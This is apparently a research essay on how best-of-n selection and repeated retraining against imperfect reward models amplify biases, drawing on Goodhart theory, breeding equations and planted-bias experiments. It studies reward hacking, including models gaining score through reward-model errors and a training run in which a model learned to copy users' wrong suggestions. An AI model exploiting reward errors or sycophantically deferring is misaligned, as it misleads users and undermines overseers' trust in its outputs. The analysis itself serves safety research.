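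A more accurate reward model delayed the decline in quality and made it smaller. With 2.5 degrees of freedom, raising the correlation from 0.5 to 0.95 moved the peak from 12 candidates to 32 and reduced the later loss from 0.50 to 0.30 standard deviations.

### Why selection finds quality and bias together

A point of quality raises the score as much as a point from the bonus for lists. If the score's errors have a light tail, a very high score is strong evidence that an answer has features that raise scores, so both good answers and lists become more common among the winners. If the errors have a heavy tail, a very high score is mostly evidence of a large error, and selection eventually favors neither good answers nor lists. This limits the bias, but only because selection also stops improving quality.

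The bias still reduces quality only slightly, as in the earlier example without random error. Suppose that quality and error are both normal and each accounts for half the variance of the score before the bonus is added. If 10 percent of candidates get a bonus of 0.5, the average quality of winners with a score of 3 falls from 1.50 to 1.42 above the average candidate's.

The bonus for lists rarely matters, however, when quality itself has a heavy tail, meaning that a few answers are far better than the others. This could happen with a hard proof, when only an occasional candidate contains the key idea. If the errors are light-tailed, selection still finds such an answer, whether or not it is a list. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026) similarly argues that heavy-tailed scores are compatible with steady improvement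 if the correct answers, rather than the incorrect ones, make up the tail. A plot of the scores alone therefore can't show whether a heavy tail helps or hurts selection.

### Heavy-tailed errors and the measured scores

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies selection by threshold and reaches similar conclusions without assuming that quality has an upper limit. If errors are independent of quality and have a heavy tail, and the tail of quality is sufficiently lighter, then the average quality of the accepted answers returns to the base model's average as the threshold rises. Kwa and colleagues call this outcome catastrophic Goodhart. It happens because a very high score is more likely to come from an enormous error on an ordinary answer than from moderately high quality combined with a moderately large error.

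They also prove that if the tail of the error thins out faster than any exponential, and quality has no upper limit, the average quality of the accepted answers grows without limit. Normal errors have such a tail. Laplace errors don't meet the conditions of either theorem.

A related problem arises in training, where developers often penalize KL divergence to stop a model from exploiting errors in the score. Kwa and colleagues show that when scores have a heavy tail, a model can reach any average score with almost no divergence. It can do this by raising the chance of a score above some very high value t to about c/t, which adds about c to the average. As t increases, the required change in behaviour becomes negligible. This can't happen when scores are normally distributed, because by Mroueh's bound a large gain in score then requires a large divergence.

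Kwa and colleagues looked at the scores of two open reward models, a small one based on Pythia 1.4B and a larger one called Starling 7B-alpha. Starling's scores for 16,000 short texts written by a Llama chat model were approximately normal, as were the small model's scores for random strings of tokens. Starling's scores for 30,000 random strings were harder to classify but still consistent with a light tail.

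Sampling reveals little about events rarer than one in 16,000, so the researchers also searched for token sequences with unusually high Starling scores. The best one scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33 for the Llama texts. Producing it 1 percent of the time would raise the average score by about 0.02 and add more than 13 nats of KL divergence, whereas the heavy-tailed theorem requires a large increase in score for very little divergence.

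These measurements are of the whole score, not the error alone. A light-tailed score suggests a light-tailed error, because error and quality would otherwise have to cancel at the extremes, but it does not show that the error is independent of quality. The search also covered only a tiny part of the possible inputs. The study, published in 2024, tested only two reward models, so its results may not hold for models trained since then on other data.

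### Errors that depend on quality

Kwa and colleagues note that error and quality don't seem to be independent in practice. They use this to explain why other researchers saw true quality fall under selection even though reward models appear to have light tails. In their example, quality is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and the reward model is right on average at every level of quality. Scores for answers within one standard deviation of average quality have normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 2, and scores for all other answers equal their exact quality.

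As the threshold rises, almost all accepted answers come from the middle group rather than from the best answers, because a high score is more likely to come from a large error than from extreme quality. Kwa and colleagues put the limiting quality at 0, the base model's average. The correct limit is 1, the top of the middle group, because within that group better answers still need smaller errors to pass the threshold. With either limit, errors that have light tails and no average bias cap quality, which independent errors would not do.

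Best-of-n sampling can also do worse than picking at random. Gui and colleagues' "scale beats shift" result implies that if errors are normally distributed but their size depends on quality, the winners converge on the quality level with the largest errors. If the worst answers have the most variable scores, selection eventually returns the worst answers. In their simulations of this case, quality ranged from −1.73 to 1.73 with an average of 0. The winners' quality peaked at 4 candidates when the correlation between score and quality was 0.5, and at 32 when it was 0.8. The largest fall from the peak was 1.94, which left the winners below the average candidate.

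The reward model with a correlation of 0.8 ranked 83 percent of pairs correctly. A developer who looked only at that figure would have no reason to expect a decline. At correlations of 0.9 and above, the simulation showed no decline up to its limit of 512 candidates.

Yano and colleagues analyse the same effect for problems with a right answer. Suppose the scores of correct and wrong answers are normally distributed, with means μc and μw and standard deviations σc and σw. Choosing the higher-scoring of two candidates is more accurate than taking one if a correct answer outscores a wrong one more than half the time, which happens when μc is larger than μw. For very large n, the means matter only if the standard deviations are equal. Otherwise the highest-scoring answer almost always comes from the group with the larger standard deviation, even if its mean is lower.

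Wrong answers could plausibly be the more variable group, since some are obviously wrong and others are persuasive. Yano and colleagues often found this pattern in real scores. To estimate when the wrong answers catch up, they approximate the top score in each group by its mean plus its standard deviation times √(2 ln n). Setting the two approximations equal gives

n* = exp[(μc − μw)² / (2(σw − σc)²)]

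With a mean gap of 1 and a spread gap of 0.3, the crossing point n* is about 260 candidates. Reducing the spread gap to 0.2 raises it to about 270,000.

Yano and colleagues describe n* as an approximate crossing point, not the best number of candidates, which can be much smaller. Suppose the spreads are 1 and 1.3, and half of the candidates are correct. Accuracy then peaks at about 71 percent near 15 candidates, falls to about 64 percent at n* (about 260), and returns to 50 percent only after several thousand. A developer who treated n* as a safe maximum would generate about 245 extra candidates and get worse answers.

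Even in the favourable case, where the scores of correct answers vary more than those of wrong answers, the error rate falls slowly as n grows if the reward model is imperfect. A perfect selector returns a wrong answer only when no candidate is correct, and the chance of that falls exponentially with n. For an imperfect reward model with normally distributed scores, Yano and colleagues find that the chance of returning a wrong answer falls more slowly, roughly as a power of n.

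### Is overoptimization inevitable?

The initial direction and the eventual winner in Yano and colleagues' analysis combine into four patterns, and Khalaf and colleagues describe the same four in more general terms. They consider how true quality varies with an answer's rank by proxy score. Their central theorem, which they title "Inevitability of Reward Hacking", holds that expected true quality has at most one turning point as selection gets stronger. It covers best-of-n and a variant in which the number of candidates is random. The pattern depends on the two ends of the ranking:

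| Quality among the lowest-scoring answers | Quality among the highest-scoring answers | Effect of stronger selection on quality |
|---|---|---|
| Rises with score | Rises with score | Improves throughout |
| Rises with score | Falls with score | Improves, then declines |
| Falls with score | Rises with score | Declines, then improves |
| Falls with score | Falls with score | Declines throughout |

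Overoptimization, the second row, requires quality to fall as the score rises among the highest-scoring answers, and many reward models may not meet that condition. A reward model with independent normal errors does not meet it, according to Gui and colleagues' result for concave log densities. The theorem restricts the shape of the curve but allows steady improvement, so "inevitability" is a misleading name for it.

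The table can also mislead at small n, because it treats selection strength as continuous and starts from selection so weak that it favours the lowest-scoring answers, whereas a developer starts with one candidate. If quality rises slightly over the lowest-scoring tenth of answers and then falls steadily, the second row applies, but the decline begins as soon as the developer adds a second candidate. The comparison of two candidates is the right test for that first step.

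The claim of a single turning point is also too broad. Khalaf and colleagues state it for any true quality that is non-negative and has an upper limit, but a simple case contradicts it. Suppose that the answers between the 50th and 90th percentiles of proxy score are correct, as are those in the top 0.1 percent, and all others are wrong. The probability that best-of-n returns a correct answer is then

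0.9^n − 0.5^n + 1 − 0.999^n

Accuracy is 40 percent with one candidate, 61 percent with 3, 5 percent with 45 and 63 percent with 1,000. It rises, falls sharply and then recovers, so it has two turning points. The proof relies on a theorem about how often a weighted average of a fixed function can change sign, but the function in the proof changes with n, the number of candidates.

Gui and colleagues prove that the curve of expected true quality against n has no more turning points than the curve of true quality against score rank. If the score-rank curve has one peak, expected quality has at most one peak too, and the developer can stop at the first n where an additional candidate does not help. In the counterexample, true quality rises, falls and rises again with score rank, so expected quality can turn twice.

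Their derivation also shows which part of the ranking matters most for each new candidate. An additional candidate changes the result only if it beats the current winner. It moves the winner past a given rank u only if all n earlier candidates lie below u and the new one lies above it, which has probability u^n(1 − u). This probability is largest at u = n/(n+1), so whether going from 99 candidates to 100 improves quality depends mostly on whether quality is rising or falling near the 99th percentile.

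For the same reason, no experiment can establish that quality will keep improving beyond the largest n tested. Suppose a reward model's errors are normally distributed, except that one answer in a million receives a heavy-tailed error. Gui and colleagues' bound implies that these rare errors change expected quality by at most 0.1 percent of its full range for any n up to 1,000. But as n grows without limit, nearly all the selected answers are ones with heavy-tailed errors, and average quality returns to that of the base model.

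## Repeated selection and what breeding theory says about it

When scores are normally distributed, one pass of best-of-n barely changes how often a slightly favoured feature appears, but the changes can add up if a developer repeatedly selects answers and retrains the model on them. Animal breeders similarly choose parents on a measured trait, breed from them and repeat, and traits they didn't select for often change too. Two equations from evolutionary biology and breeding apply to best-of-n almost unchanged and help show when a slight bias stays slight over many rounds.

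### The Price equation

George Price, a chemist who later turned to evolutionary theory, published an equation in 1970 for how the average of a trait changes from one population to the next. In the notation of Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, it is

change in the average of z = Cov(w, z) + E(w·Δz)

Here z is a parent's value of the trait, Δz is the difference in the trait between its offspring and itself, and w is its relative fitness. Relative fitness is the offspring's share of the new population divided by the parent's share of the old one, so it averages 1. The covariance measures selection, and is positive when parents with more of the trait leave more offspring. The second term, transmission, covers every way offspring differ from their parents.

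The derivation starts from the new average of z, which is the average of w(z + Δz) over the parents. Subtracting the old average leaves E(wz) − E(z) + E(w·Δz). Because w averages 1, the first two terms equal the covariance of w and z.

In best-of-n, the "parents" are the base model's answers and the "offspring" are the winners. An answer at position u in the ranking is n·u^(n−1) times as common among winners as among candidates, so that density is its relative fitness. With 16 candidates, fitness is 13.8 at the 99th percentile, 1 at the 83rd and 0.0005 at the median. Selection doesn't alter the text of an answer, so the transmission term is zero and

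change in a feature's share = Cov(n·u^(n−1), feature)

This is the earlier integral for the share of winners with the feature, minus the base rate.

The equation is an identity, so it can't predict anything by itself. Gardner mentions critics who compare it to the footballer's joke that a team wins by scoring more goals than the other side. Calculating the covariance still requires knowing how common the feature is at each rank. The equation is useful because it separates selection from everything else and holds for any distribution of scores. It also applies outside biology: in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law*, Frank (2025) derives gradient descent and Bayesian updating from the same starting point.

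The covariance also equals the slope of fitness on the trait times the trait's variance. For a feature that is either present or absent, the variance is p(1−p), where p is the share of the population with the feature. For a given slope, selection therefore changes that share fastest when it is 50 percent.

### The breeder's equation and correlated response

Breeders need predictions, and they get them by adding assumptions about inheritance. The simplest version of the breeder's equation is

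R = h²S

S, the selection differential, is how far the chosen parents exceed the population average. R is how far their offspring exceed it, and h², the heritability, is the share of the trait's variance that comes from the kind of genetic differences parents pass on. If the parents are 1,000 kilograms above average for milk yield, counting both genetic and environmental effects, and heritability is 0.4, their daughters should average 400 kilograms above the population. *Multiscale selection in spatially structured populations* identifies S with the covariance in the Price equation.

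*Genetic parameters and genomic prediction accuracy for piling behaviour*, a 2026 study of laying hens, uses another common form:

R = i × ρ × σ_A

The selection intensity, i, is how many standard deviations the selected animals lie above average on the measure the breeder ranks them by. The accuracy, ρ, is the correlation between that measure and the animals' genetic values, and σ_A is the standard deviation of those values.

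For best-of-n with normal scores, the selection intensity is exactly the expected maximum of n standard normal draws: 1.77 for 16 candidates and 2.07 for 32. The usual textbook formula gives higher values because it assumes the breeder keeps the top fraction of an infinitely large population. It gives 1.97 instead of 1.77 for one in 16, and 1.27 instead of 1.03 for one in 4. *Optimization of family sizes in sets of crosses*, a paper on plant breeding, points out this overestimate and uses the expected values of ranked normal draws instead.

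The same equation predicts the gain in true quality if the ranking measure is the proxy score and ρ is its correlation with true quality. If quality and error are independent and normal with equal variance, ρ is 0.71, so best-of-16 raises true quality by 1.25 standard deviations, compared with 1.77 with a perfect proxy.

Selecting for one trait can also change others, which breeders call a correlated response. *Genetic parameters and potential of reducing tail and ear damage in pigs* predicts the change in a second trait by multiplying the response in the selected trait by the genetic correlation between the two, with both responses in genetic standard deviations. Orive (2018) derives the correlated response from the genetic covariance in lecture notes. The earlier formula for the extra length of a winning answer has the same structure, with proxy score as the selected trait and length as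 the second. It has no heritability term because the user receives the winner itself, not its offspring.

### Milk yield and fertility in dairy cows

*Genome changes due to artificial selection in U.S. Holstein cattle* (Ma, Sonstegard and colleagues, 2019) reports that annual milk yield rose 79 percent between 1964 and 2004, from 6,309 to 11,324 kilograms per cow. Over the same period, the time a cow needed to conceive grew by about 30 days. Breeders had no reason to want less fertile cows, but they had no genetic evaluation for fertility until 2003.

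A University of Minnesota experiment helps separate the effect of selection from that of changes in feeding or farm management, which could also have caused such a decline. Since 1964 the university had kept one line of Holsteins without selection and another selected for high milk yield, both under the same conditions. Milk yield and fertility stayed the same in the unselected line but followed the national trend in the selected line.

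Ma and colleagues also compared the animals' DNA and found that selection had affected roughly 40 percent of the genome. In the affected regions that contained known fertility genes, variants that raised milk yield tended to lower fertility, and this relationship was stronger than across the genome as a whole. One variant of a gene associated with male infertility had a frequency of 99 percent in the unselected line but 39 percent in recent cows. But they found no variant that selection had driven to 100 percent, so 40 years of selection had not exhausted the genetic variation.

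A correlated change can be hard to notice in a single generation. *Breeding Dairy Cattle for Female Fertility and Production* (Weller, Gershoni and Ezra, 2022) estimates a genetic correlation of −0.38 between protein yield and conception in Israeli dairy cattle, with heritabilities of 0.4 and 0.05 respectively. If breeders kept only the top tenth of animals for protein yield, the equations would predict that in the next generation protein yield would rise by 0.70 standard deviations and conception would fall by only 0.09 standard deviations. The fall would be easy to miss among the ordinary differences between cows, but it would recur in each generation.

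The decline was reversible. *Factors That Optimize Reproductive Efficiency in Dairy Herds* reports that US cows' pregnancy rates have risen since 2000, and attributes this partly to selection for reproductive and health traits and partly to better management. Other livestock show similar side effects. In *Unintended consequences of selection for increased production*, van Marle-Köster and Visser (2021) report that selecting pigs for fast growth and leanness made a stress syndrome associated with pale, soft meat more common.

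### Eleven rounds of best-of-32

Suppose that 10 percent of a model's answers are lists and that the reward model gives lists a bonus of 0.1 standard deviations. The rest of the score follows the same normal distribution for lists and prose. A developer runs best-of-32 on many prompts, fine-tunes the model on the winners and repeats the process with the same reward model.

In the first round, the average winning score is about 2.08, including the bonus. The log-odds rule gives a rise of 0.1 × 2.08 − 0.005, or about 0.2, so lists make up 12 percent of the winners. The results of later rounds depend on what the retrained model inherits.

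After the first round, the model may write lists 12 percent of the time, while its candidates' scores vary as much as before and still follow a normal distribution. The average score may have risen, but this doesn't matter because best-of-n compares only candidates from the same model. Under these conditions, each later round adds another 0.2 to the log-odds of writing a list. Going from 10 to 50 percent requires a rise of 2.2, which takes about eleven rounds.

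The other possibility is that the model reproduces the distribution of winners exactly. After one round, an answer lies below position u in the original ranking with probability u^n. The best of n such answers lies below u with probability (u^n)^n, or u^(n²). Two rounds of best-of-n are therefore equivalent to one round of best-of-n², and t rounds to one of best-of-n^t. Eleven rounds of best-of-32 are equivalent to a single choice from 32^11 candidates, about 3.6 × 10^16. The winner of that choice scores only about 8.4 on average, so lists reach just 20 percent.

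| Rounds of best-of-32 | Lists, if other variation is restored | Lists, if winners are reproduced exactly |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% |
| 1 | 12% | 12% |
| 5 | 24% | 16% |
| 11 | 51% | 20% |
| 20 | 87% | 26% |

The winners of the first round have only about half the original spread in score, and most are already near the top of the original ranking. A model that reproduces them exactly must find ever rarer answers to improve further, so each round selects less strongly than the last. Selection stays as strong as in the first round if the original spread returns before each new round.

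Eleven rounds use 352 candidates per prompt. Choosing the best of 352 in a single pass would produce lists only 13 percent of the time, and reaching 50 percent that way would take about 10^107 candidates.

If lists and prose are equally good, the bonus does almost no direct harm to quality over the eleven rounds. It adds at most 0.25 percent to the variance of the score, which reduces each round's gain in the rest of the score by about a tenth of one percent.

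### What restores variation

In animals, sexual reproduction reshuffles the parents' genes, and mutation adds new variants. Feed, weather and disease also differ from one animal to the next. A cow that gave a lot of milk because she was well fed does not pass the feed on to her daughters, and their own conditions vary again. The heritability of 0.4 for protein yield means that inherited differences account for only two fifths of the variance.

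Fine-tuning probably has a similar effect. The training set contains one or a few selected answers for each of many prompts. A model can easily learn what these answers have in common, such as list formatting. The wording that gave one answer an unusually high score is less likely to carry over, especially if the next round uses new prompts. Random sampling produces new wordings and new mistakes, and the reward model makes new errors in scoring them. In breeding terms, formatting would have high heritability, and score differences due to luck would have low heritability.

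This is an argument about how fine-tuning is likely to work, and real models may fall between the two cases in the table. Developers can measure where their own model falls by calculating what breeders call realized heritability, which is the response divided by the selection differential. If lists make up 10 percent of a model's answers, 12 percent of the selected answers and 11 percent of the retrained model's answers, the realized heritability of list formatting is 0.5. At that rate, lists would take about 22 rounds to reach 50 percent of answers, instead of 11.

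Retraining can also narrow the distribution of a model's scores while leaving it normal, which makes the bonus larger relative to the remaining variation. If the standard deviation halves after the first round and stays there, δ doubles to 0.2, and lists reach 50 percent after about six rounds. A loss of diversity therefore speeds up the spread of a feature when the model produces a narrower normal distribution, but slows it when the model reproduces the lopsided distribution of past winners.

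### Models retrained on curated outputs

Image generators are an everyday example of this loop. Midjourney shows a user four images for a prompt, the user picks one, and the chosen images can end up in the training data of later models. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) analyses repeated retraining on such choices. In this analysis, a user sees K images and picks one with probability proportional to e^r, where r is the image's reward. This is soft best-of-n with K candidates. The next model reproduces the distribution of chosen images exactly.

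One round can make an image at most K times as probable, just as best-of-n can make an answer at most n times as probable. For very large K, each round multiplies an image's probability by e^r and rescales, so after t rounds the factor is e^(tr). Ferbach and colleagues point out that the resulting distribution solves a standard problem in reinforcement learning from human feedback, which is to maximize reward minus β times the KL divergence from the original model, with β equal to 1/t. Running more rounds therefore has the same effect as weakening the penalty for departing from the original model.

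If a feature adds b to the reward independently of everything else, each round adds b to its log-odds. A bonus of 0.1 takes a feature from 10 to 50 percent in 22 rounds. The rise is steady because this calculation assumes an unlimited number of candidates, whereas in the best-of-32 calculation, exact inheritance made each round weaker than the last. If the rest of the reward is normal with a standard deviation of 1, its average after eleven rounds is 11 standard deviations above the start. Fewer than one in 10^27 of the original outputs reach that level, so a sample of any practical size would almost certainly contain none.

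Ferbach and colleagues also prove that the average of e^r rises by an amount at least proportional to its variance. The Price equation gives this result directly for large K. Fitness is e^r divided by its average, so the increase in the average of e^r is the variance of e^r divided by that average. If rewards have an upper limit, the variance eventually vanishes and the model produces only outputs with the highest reward the original model could reach. If only lists can reach that reward, lists end up at 100 percent, however small the bonus. The proof doesn't apply to exactly normal rewards, which have no upper limit. With unlimited candidates, the average of such rewards rises forever and the variance of the rewards stays the same.

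The researchers tested the process on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes. In each of ten rounds, a model generated 50,000 images and the researchers kept 2,500 for retraining. When the reward was a classifier's probability that an image showed an airplane, the model collapsed to airplanes. In a second experiment, the reward was the classifier's confidence in whichever class it found most likely. The researchers had not chosen to favour any class, but the classifier was more confident about some classes than others, and the class proportions grew steadily more unequal.

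#### Fresh reference data

Mixing in data that didn't go through selection limits this drift. In the second experiment, when two thirds of the images in each training set were real, the proportions stayed roughly equal while the average reward rose and then levelled off. Ferbach and colleagues prove a limit on how far the model can move from the reference distribution, measured by KL divergence. Their proof requires selected images to make up less than 1/K of the training set, which is about 3 percent when choosing among 32 candidates. The guarantee therefore does not cover a developer who trains mostly on selected answers.

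Suppose, in the list example, that a fixed fraction of every training set consists of reference answers, 10 percent of which are lists, and that the variation in the rest of the score returns each round. With half reference data, lists level off at 12 percent; with 20 percent reference data, at 27 percent; and with 10 percent, at 55 percent. Any fixed share of reference data keeps lists below 100 percent, but the ceiling is high when the share is small.

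The reward may also change between rounds. Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, assume that users' preferences drift towards what the model already produces. A chatbot trained on its users' ratings, as OpenAI's ChatGPT partly is, could enter a similar loop. Without reference data, the theory allows many end states, in each of which the model produces a single kind of output that users have come to prefer. The starting point determines which one the model reaches. In a CIFAR-10 experiment where preferences initially favoured airplanes, the share of airplanes rose from about 10 percent to more than 95 percent in 20 rounds. Cats became dominant instead when preferences initially favoured them.

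When 90 percent of each batch came from the original images, the class proportions stayed near equal from either starting point. Wei and colleagues prove that enough reference data leads to a single end state regardless of the start, but their proof requires far more reference data than the experiment used. At the experiment's preference strength, it allows less than one selected image in ten billion, and even as preferences become very weak, it allows at most one in six. They acknowledge that their constants describe the worst case. The experiment is evidence that reference data can remove the effect of the starting point even when there is much less of it than the proof requires.

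The composition of the reference data also matters. Another run began with a preference for airplanes and used half selected images and half reference images, with all classes equally common in the reference set. After 20 rounds, frogs, horses, ships and trucks each accounted for 6 to 8 percent of the output. A reference set designed to favour these four classes kept them at 8 to 11 percent, even though it made up only a third of each batch.

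*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (Wei and Zhang, 2025) considers what happens when some of the people choosing have different aims from ordinary users. Ordinary users' average reward still rises if the covariance between the two groups' rewards is positive. If it is negative, the average may not rise, and mixing in real data does not by itself guarantee that it will.

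### Features that accompany reward

A feature can spread even if the reward model gives it no bonus. Suppose the reward model ignores formatting, but the base model's lists happen to contain better content, worth 0.1 standard deviations on average. The first round of best-of-32 raises the share of lists from 10 to 12 percent, exactly as a bonus of that size would, because selection uses only the total score.

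The difference between a direct bonus for lists and an association with good content matters in later rounds. If the reward model adds a bonus to every list, even a poor one, lists keep their advantage for as long as the reward model stays the same. If lists score higher only because they tend to have better content, the advantage lasts only while that remains true. Fine-tuning might weaken the association by teaching the model to use lists for mediocre content or to put good content into prose. If each round halves the association, the log-odds of a list rise by at most about 0.4 in total, however many rounds there are, and lists never exceed about 14 percent.

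Biologists similarly distinguish two causes of genetic correlation. Sometimes one gene affects both traits. Van Marle-Köster and Visser describe how an inactive myostatin gene gives cattle more muscle but also makes calving more difficult. Sometimes two genes merely lie close together on a chromosome, and reshuffling gradually separates them. In this second case, biologists say the unselected gene hitchhikes.

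Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, apply this idea to reinforcement learning. They define a hitchhiker as a trait that the reward does not explicitly target but that becomes more or less common as training changes the probabilities of answers. They derive the Price equation for a training step, where an answer's fitness is its probability after the step divided by its probability before.

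The simplest test uses a table of 512 prompts with 16 possible answers each. Every answer has a quality that determines its chance of reward, and some also have a trait that does not affect the reward. The trait spread over 2,000 training steps when it was more common among good answers, and declined when it was more common among poor ones.

They then trained a Qwen language model with 0.5 billion parameters on four-option arithmetic questions, rewarding it only for correct answers. Except in a control run, each prompt included a user's suggested answer, which was correct 10, 25, 50, 75 or 90 percent of the time, depending on the run. They measured sycophancy as how much more often the model picked a wrong option when the user suggested it than when the user suggested a different wrong option. This difference is 0 for a model that ignores suggestions and 1 for a model that always copies them.

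After 100 training steps, the models trained with suggestions that were correct at least half the time followed almost every wrong suggestion in the test. The suggestions had almost no effect on the other models. Averaged over three runs, the sum of the Price covariances was within 0.033 of the measured change in every condition.

The equation is an identity and must hold, so the close match confirms only that the researchers could estimate the covariance from samples. The estimate also requires the model's probabilities after each step, so Soubki and colleagues describe it as a way to account for changes, not forecast them.

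Copying suggestions is also not a pure case of hitchhiking, because copying itself earned reward during training, even though the reward formula had no term for it. A model that guesses among four options is right 25 percent of the time, while one that copies suggestions is right 50 percent of the time when half the suggestions are correct. The table of prompts is a cleaner example because the trait there never affected the chance of reward.

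Soubki and colleagues tested whether the initial correlation between reward and a feature of a model's internal activity predicts how training changes that feature. They trained a 2-billion-parameter model on school arithmetic and tracked 15 such features. Features positively correlated with correct answers before training generally became stronger, negatively correlated ones became weaker, and uncorrelated ones changed little overall. Most of the change happened in the first three to five of the 20 training steps, although accuracy kept improving after that. The initial correlation thus indicated the direction of a feature's change but not how long the change would last.

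Scoring rewritten pairs that differ in a single feature, like those of Bharadwaj and colleagues, makes it possible to distinguish a bonus from an association, because only a bonus changes the score. Soubki and colleagues describe a similar experiment on long-tailed widowbirds, in which the biologist Malte Andersson shortened some males' tails and lengthened others'. Males with lengthened tails had more mating success. Soubki and colleagues use the tail to illustrate hitchhiking, but the experiment suggests the tail is closer to a feature with a bonus, because changing it alone changed the females' choices.

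### Limits of the analogy

One pass of best-of-n has variation and selection but no inheritance or mutation. The winner goes to the user and doesn't change the base model. If 10 percent of the candidates for a prompt are lists, serving a million lists doesn't raise that percentage for the next user. Comparing a single pass to evolution is therefore misleading if it suggests that the bias builds up with use. The bias builds up only if selected answers influence later ones, for example through retraining.

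Even with retraining, a model doesn't inherit traits as a calf does, from two parents, but learns from the whole training set at once. It may apply a habit learned on one kind of prompt to another. For example, if the reward model favoured lists in answers to cooking questions, the retrained model could also use them in answers to personal questions, where the reward model never favoured them. In the Price equation, this change belongs to the transmission term, which the selection arithmetic above leaves out.

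Breeders also often compare animals across a whole population, whereas best-of-n compares only answers to the same prompt and keeps one. Accepting every answer above a fixed score threshold is closer to breeding practice, because some prompts can then contribute more answers than others. Gardner describes how the selection covariance splits into a part within groups and a part between them. If each prompt is a group, best-of-n has only the within-group part, while a threshold has both.

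The second part can spread a feature even when the reward model is neutral between lists and prose on every prompt. Suppose half the prompts are requests for recipes, where 50 percent of answers are lists and 20 percent of answers pass the threshold. The other half are requests for opinions, where 10 percent are lists and 5 percent pass. Lists make up 30 percent of all answers but 42 percent of accepted ones, because four fifths of the accepted answers are recipes. Best-of-n would leave the share at 30 percent.

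## Experiments that plant a known bias

The growth rates calculated so far depend on assumed bonuses. Experimenters can test such calculations by deliberately biasing a reward model toward a feature, using the model to select answers, and counting how often the feature appears in them. This is the most direct test of the effect because they can repeat the procedure with a reward model that lacks the bias. It works best for features that a program can count, such as bold text or a company's name.

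### Bold text and lists

Zhang and colleagues began with 71,600 comparisons that contained no bold text or lists. They then added a few pairs in which the answers differed only in format and the formatted one was labelled as better. They trained an 8-billion-parameter reward model on each mixture and tested it on 200 matched pairs per format. A neutral reward model would score the formatted answer higher about half the time.

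| Biased pairs added | Prefers bold text | Prefers lists |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51% |
| 0.14% | 61% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 66% | 74% |
| 0.70% | 88% | 77.5% |
| 1.40% | not reported | 79.5% |

The smallest dose, about 100 pairs, produced a clear preference for lists. It took several hundred pairs to produce one for bold text; the 0.7 percent dose is about 500. With only 200 test pairs, the margin of error is about 7 points, so the first increase for bold text, from 57.5 to 61 percent, could be noise.

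The best-of-n test sampled from a Llama 3 chat model that already used bold text and lists heavily. One of the reward models had both planted biases, and preferred bold text in 83 percent of matched pairs and lists in 80 percent. As n grew, the share of selected responses with bold text rose from 42.8 to 51.9 percent, and the share with lists rose from 57.1 to 64.4 percent.

The planted bias caused only part of this increase, because both formats also became more common under the baseline reward model, though usually by less than under the biased ones. The baseline reward model was nearly neutral on lists in matched pairs, so a bonus for lists is unlikely to explain the rise. The base model's better answers probably tended to contain lists, so selecting for content also selected for lists. The effect of the planted bias is therefore the difference between the increases under the biased and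 baseline reward models, which is smaller than the full 7 to 9 points.

The log-odds of bold text rose by 0.37 and those of lists by 0.31. If scores are normally distributed and all prompts are alike, the log-odds rule implies that bold answers had a total advantage of 0.36 standard deviations if the rise came from choosing among 4 candidates, 0.21 if among 16, and 0.16 if among 64. This advantage includes the bonus and any association between bold text and better content.

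Pooling the prompts hides much of the effect, however, because some prompts draw bold text far more often than others. Suppose half the prompts get bold text in 5 percent of candidates and the other half in 95 percent. If selection adds 1 to the log-odds on every prompt, the two shares rise to 12.5 and 98.1 percent. The overall share rises only from 50 to 55 percent, a gain of 0.21 in log-odds instead of 1. The true advantage of bold text in the experiment could therefore be several times the estimates above.

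An 83 percent win rate in matched pairs means that adding bold text raised the reward model's score in 83 percent of pairs. It doesn't measure the size of the increase, so it cannot show how much the bias will affect best-of-n. If a reward model always added a hundredth of a standard deviation for bold text, its win rate would be 100 percent, but the bias would have almost no effect on best-of-n unless many candidates tied.

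### A phrase added at random

Adding a feature to candidates at random can rule out an association between that feature and better content. In *RRM*, Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024) did this with the stock opening "Sure, here is the response:". They added it to a tenth of the preferred answers in a reward model's training data. They then sampled 8 or 64 answers per prompt from Google's Gemma 2 and added the opening to each answer with a probability of 5, 10, 20 or 50 percent.

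If 5 percent of candidates have the opening, it would also appear in 5 percent of winners if it had no effect on the reward model's scores. It can appear in at most 34 percent of winners chosen from 8 candidates and 96 percent of those chosen from 64. The ordinary reward model was more susceptible to the opening than a second one trained with extra data designed to remove such biases.

The researchers added the opening only to preferred answers, so it predicted the label almost perfectly. List-style structure was a much weaker predictor in the ordinary comparisons that Bharadwaj and colleagues counted.

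Preferences as strong as the planted ones occur in existing preference models. Zhang and colleagues also tested seven such models on matched pairs, and four of them favoured bold text at least 95 percent of the time. The strongest planted preference for bold text in the table above was 88 percent.

### One round of training compared with three

In the training experiment mentioned earlier, Zhang and colleagues used the doubly biased reward model and started from a Llama 3 model that rarely wrote bold text. The model wrote five answers to each prompt, and direct preference optimization trained it on the best and worst. One version used all the prompts at once. The other used a third of them in each of three rounds and wrote new answers after every round, so both versions needed the same number of reward model scores.

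| Model | Answers with bold text | Answers with lists |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.37% | 27.0% |
| One round with all prompts | 4.2% | 44.8% |
| Three rounds with a third of the prompts each | 26.9% | 55.6% |

After its first round, the second model had seen only a third as many prompts as the model trained on all of them at once, but it had about as much bias. Scoring more answers from the original model therefore added little bias, while scoring answers from the retrained model added a lot. This agrees with the breeding calculation, in which many rounds with few candidates changed a feature's share far more than one round with many candidates.

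The growth slowed after the first round. The log-odds of bold text rose by 2.5 in the single large round and by 4.6 over the three smaller ones. If the first small round also added about 2.5, the next two added only about 1 each. The comparison with best-of-n is approximate, because this kind of training also pushes the model away from the worst answer.

A bias nobody planted had an effect of similar size. The paper lists a model from earlier work that started from the same Llama 3 model and had the same kind of repeated training, but with a reward model trained on a larger set of ordinary comparisons. The earlier model used bold text in 41.5 percent of its answers and lists in 48.7 percent.

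### Favourable and unfavourable mentions of a name

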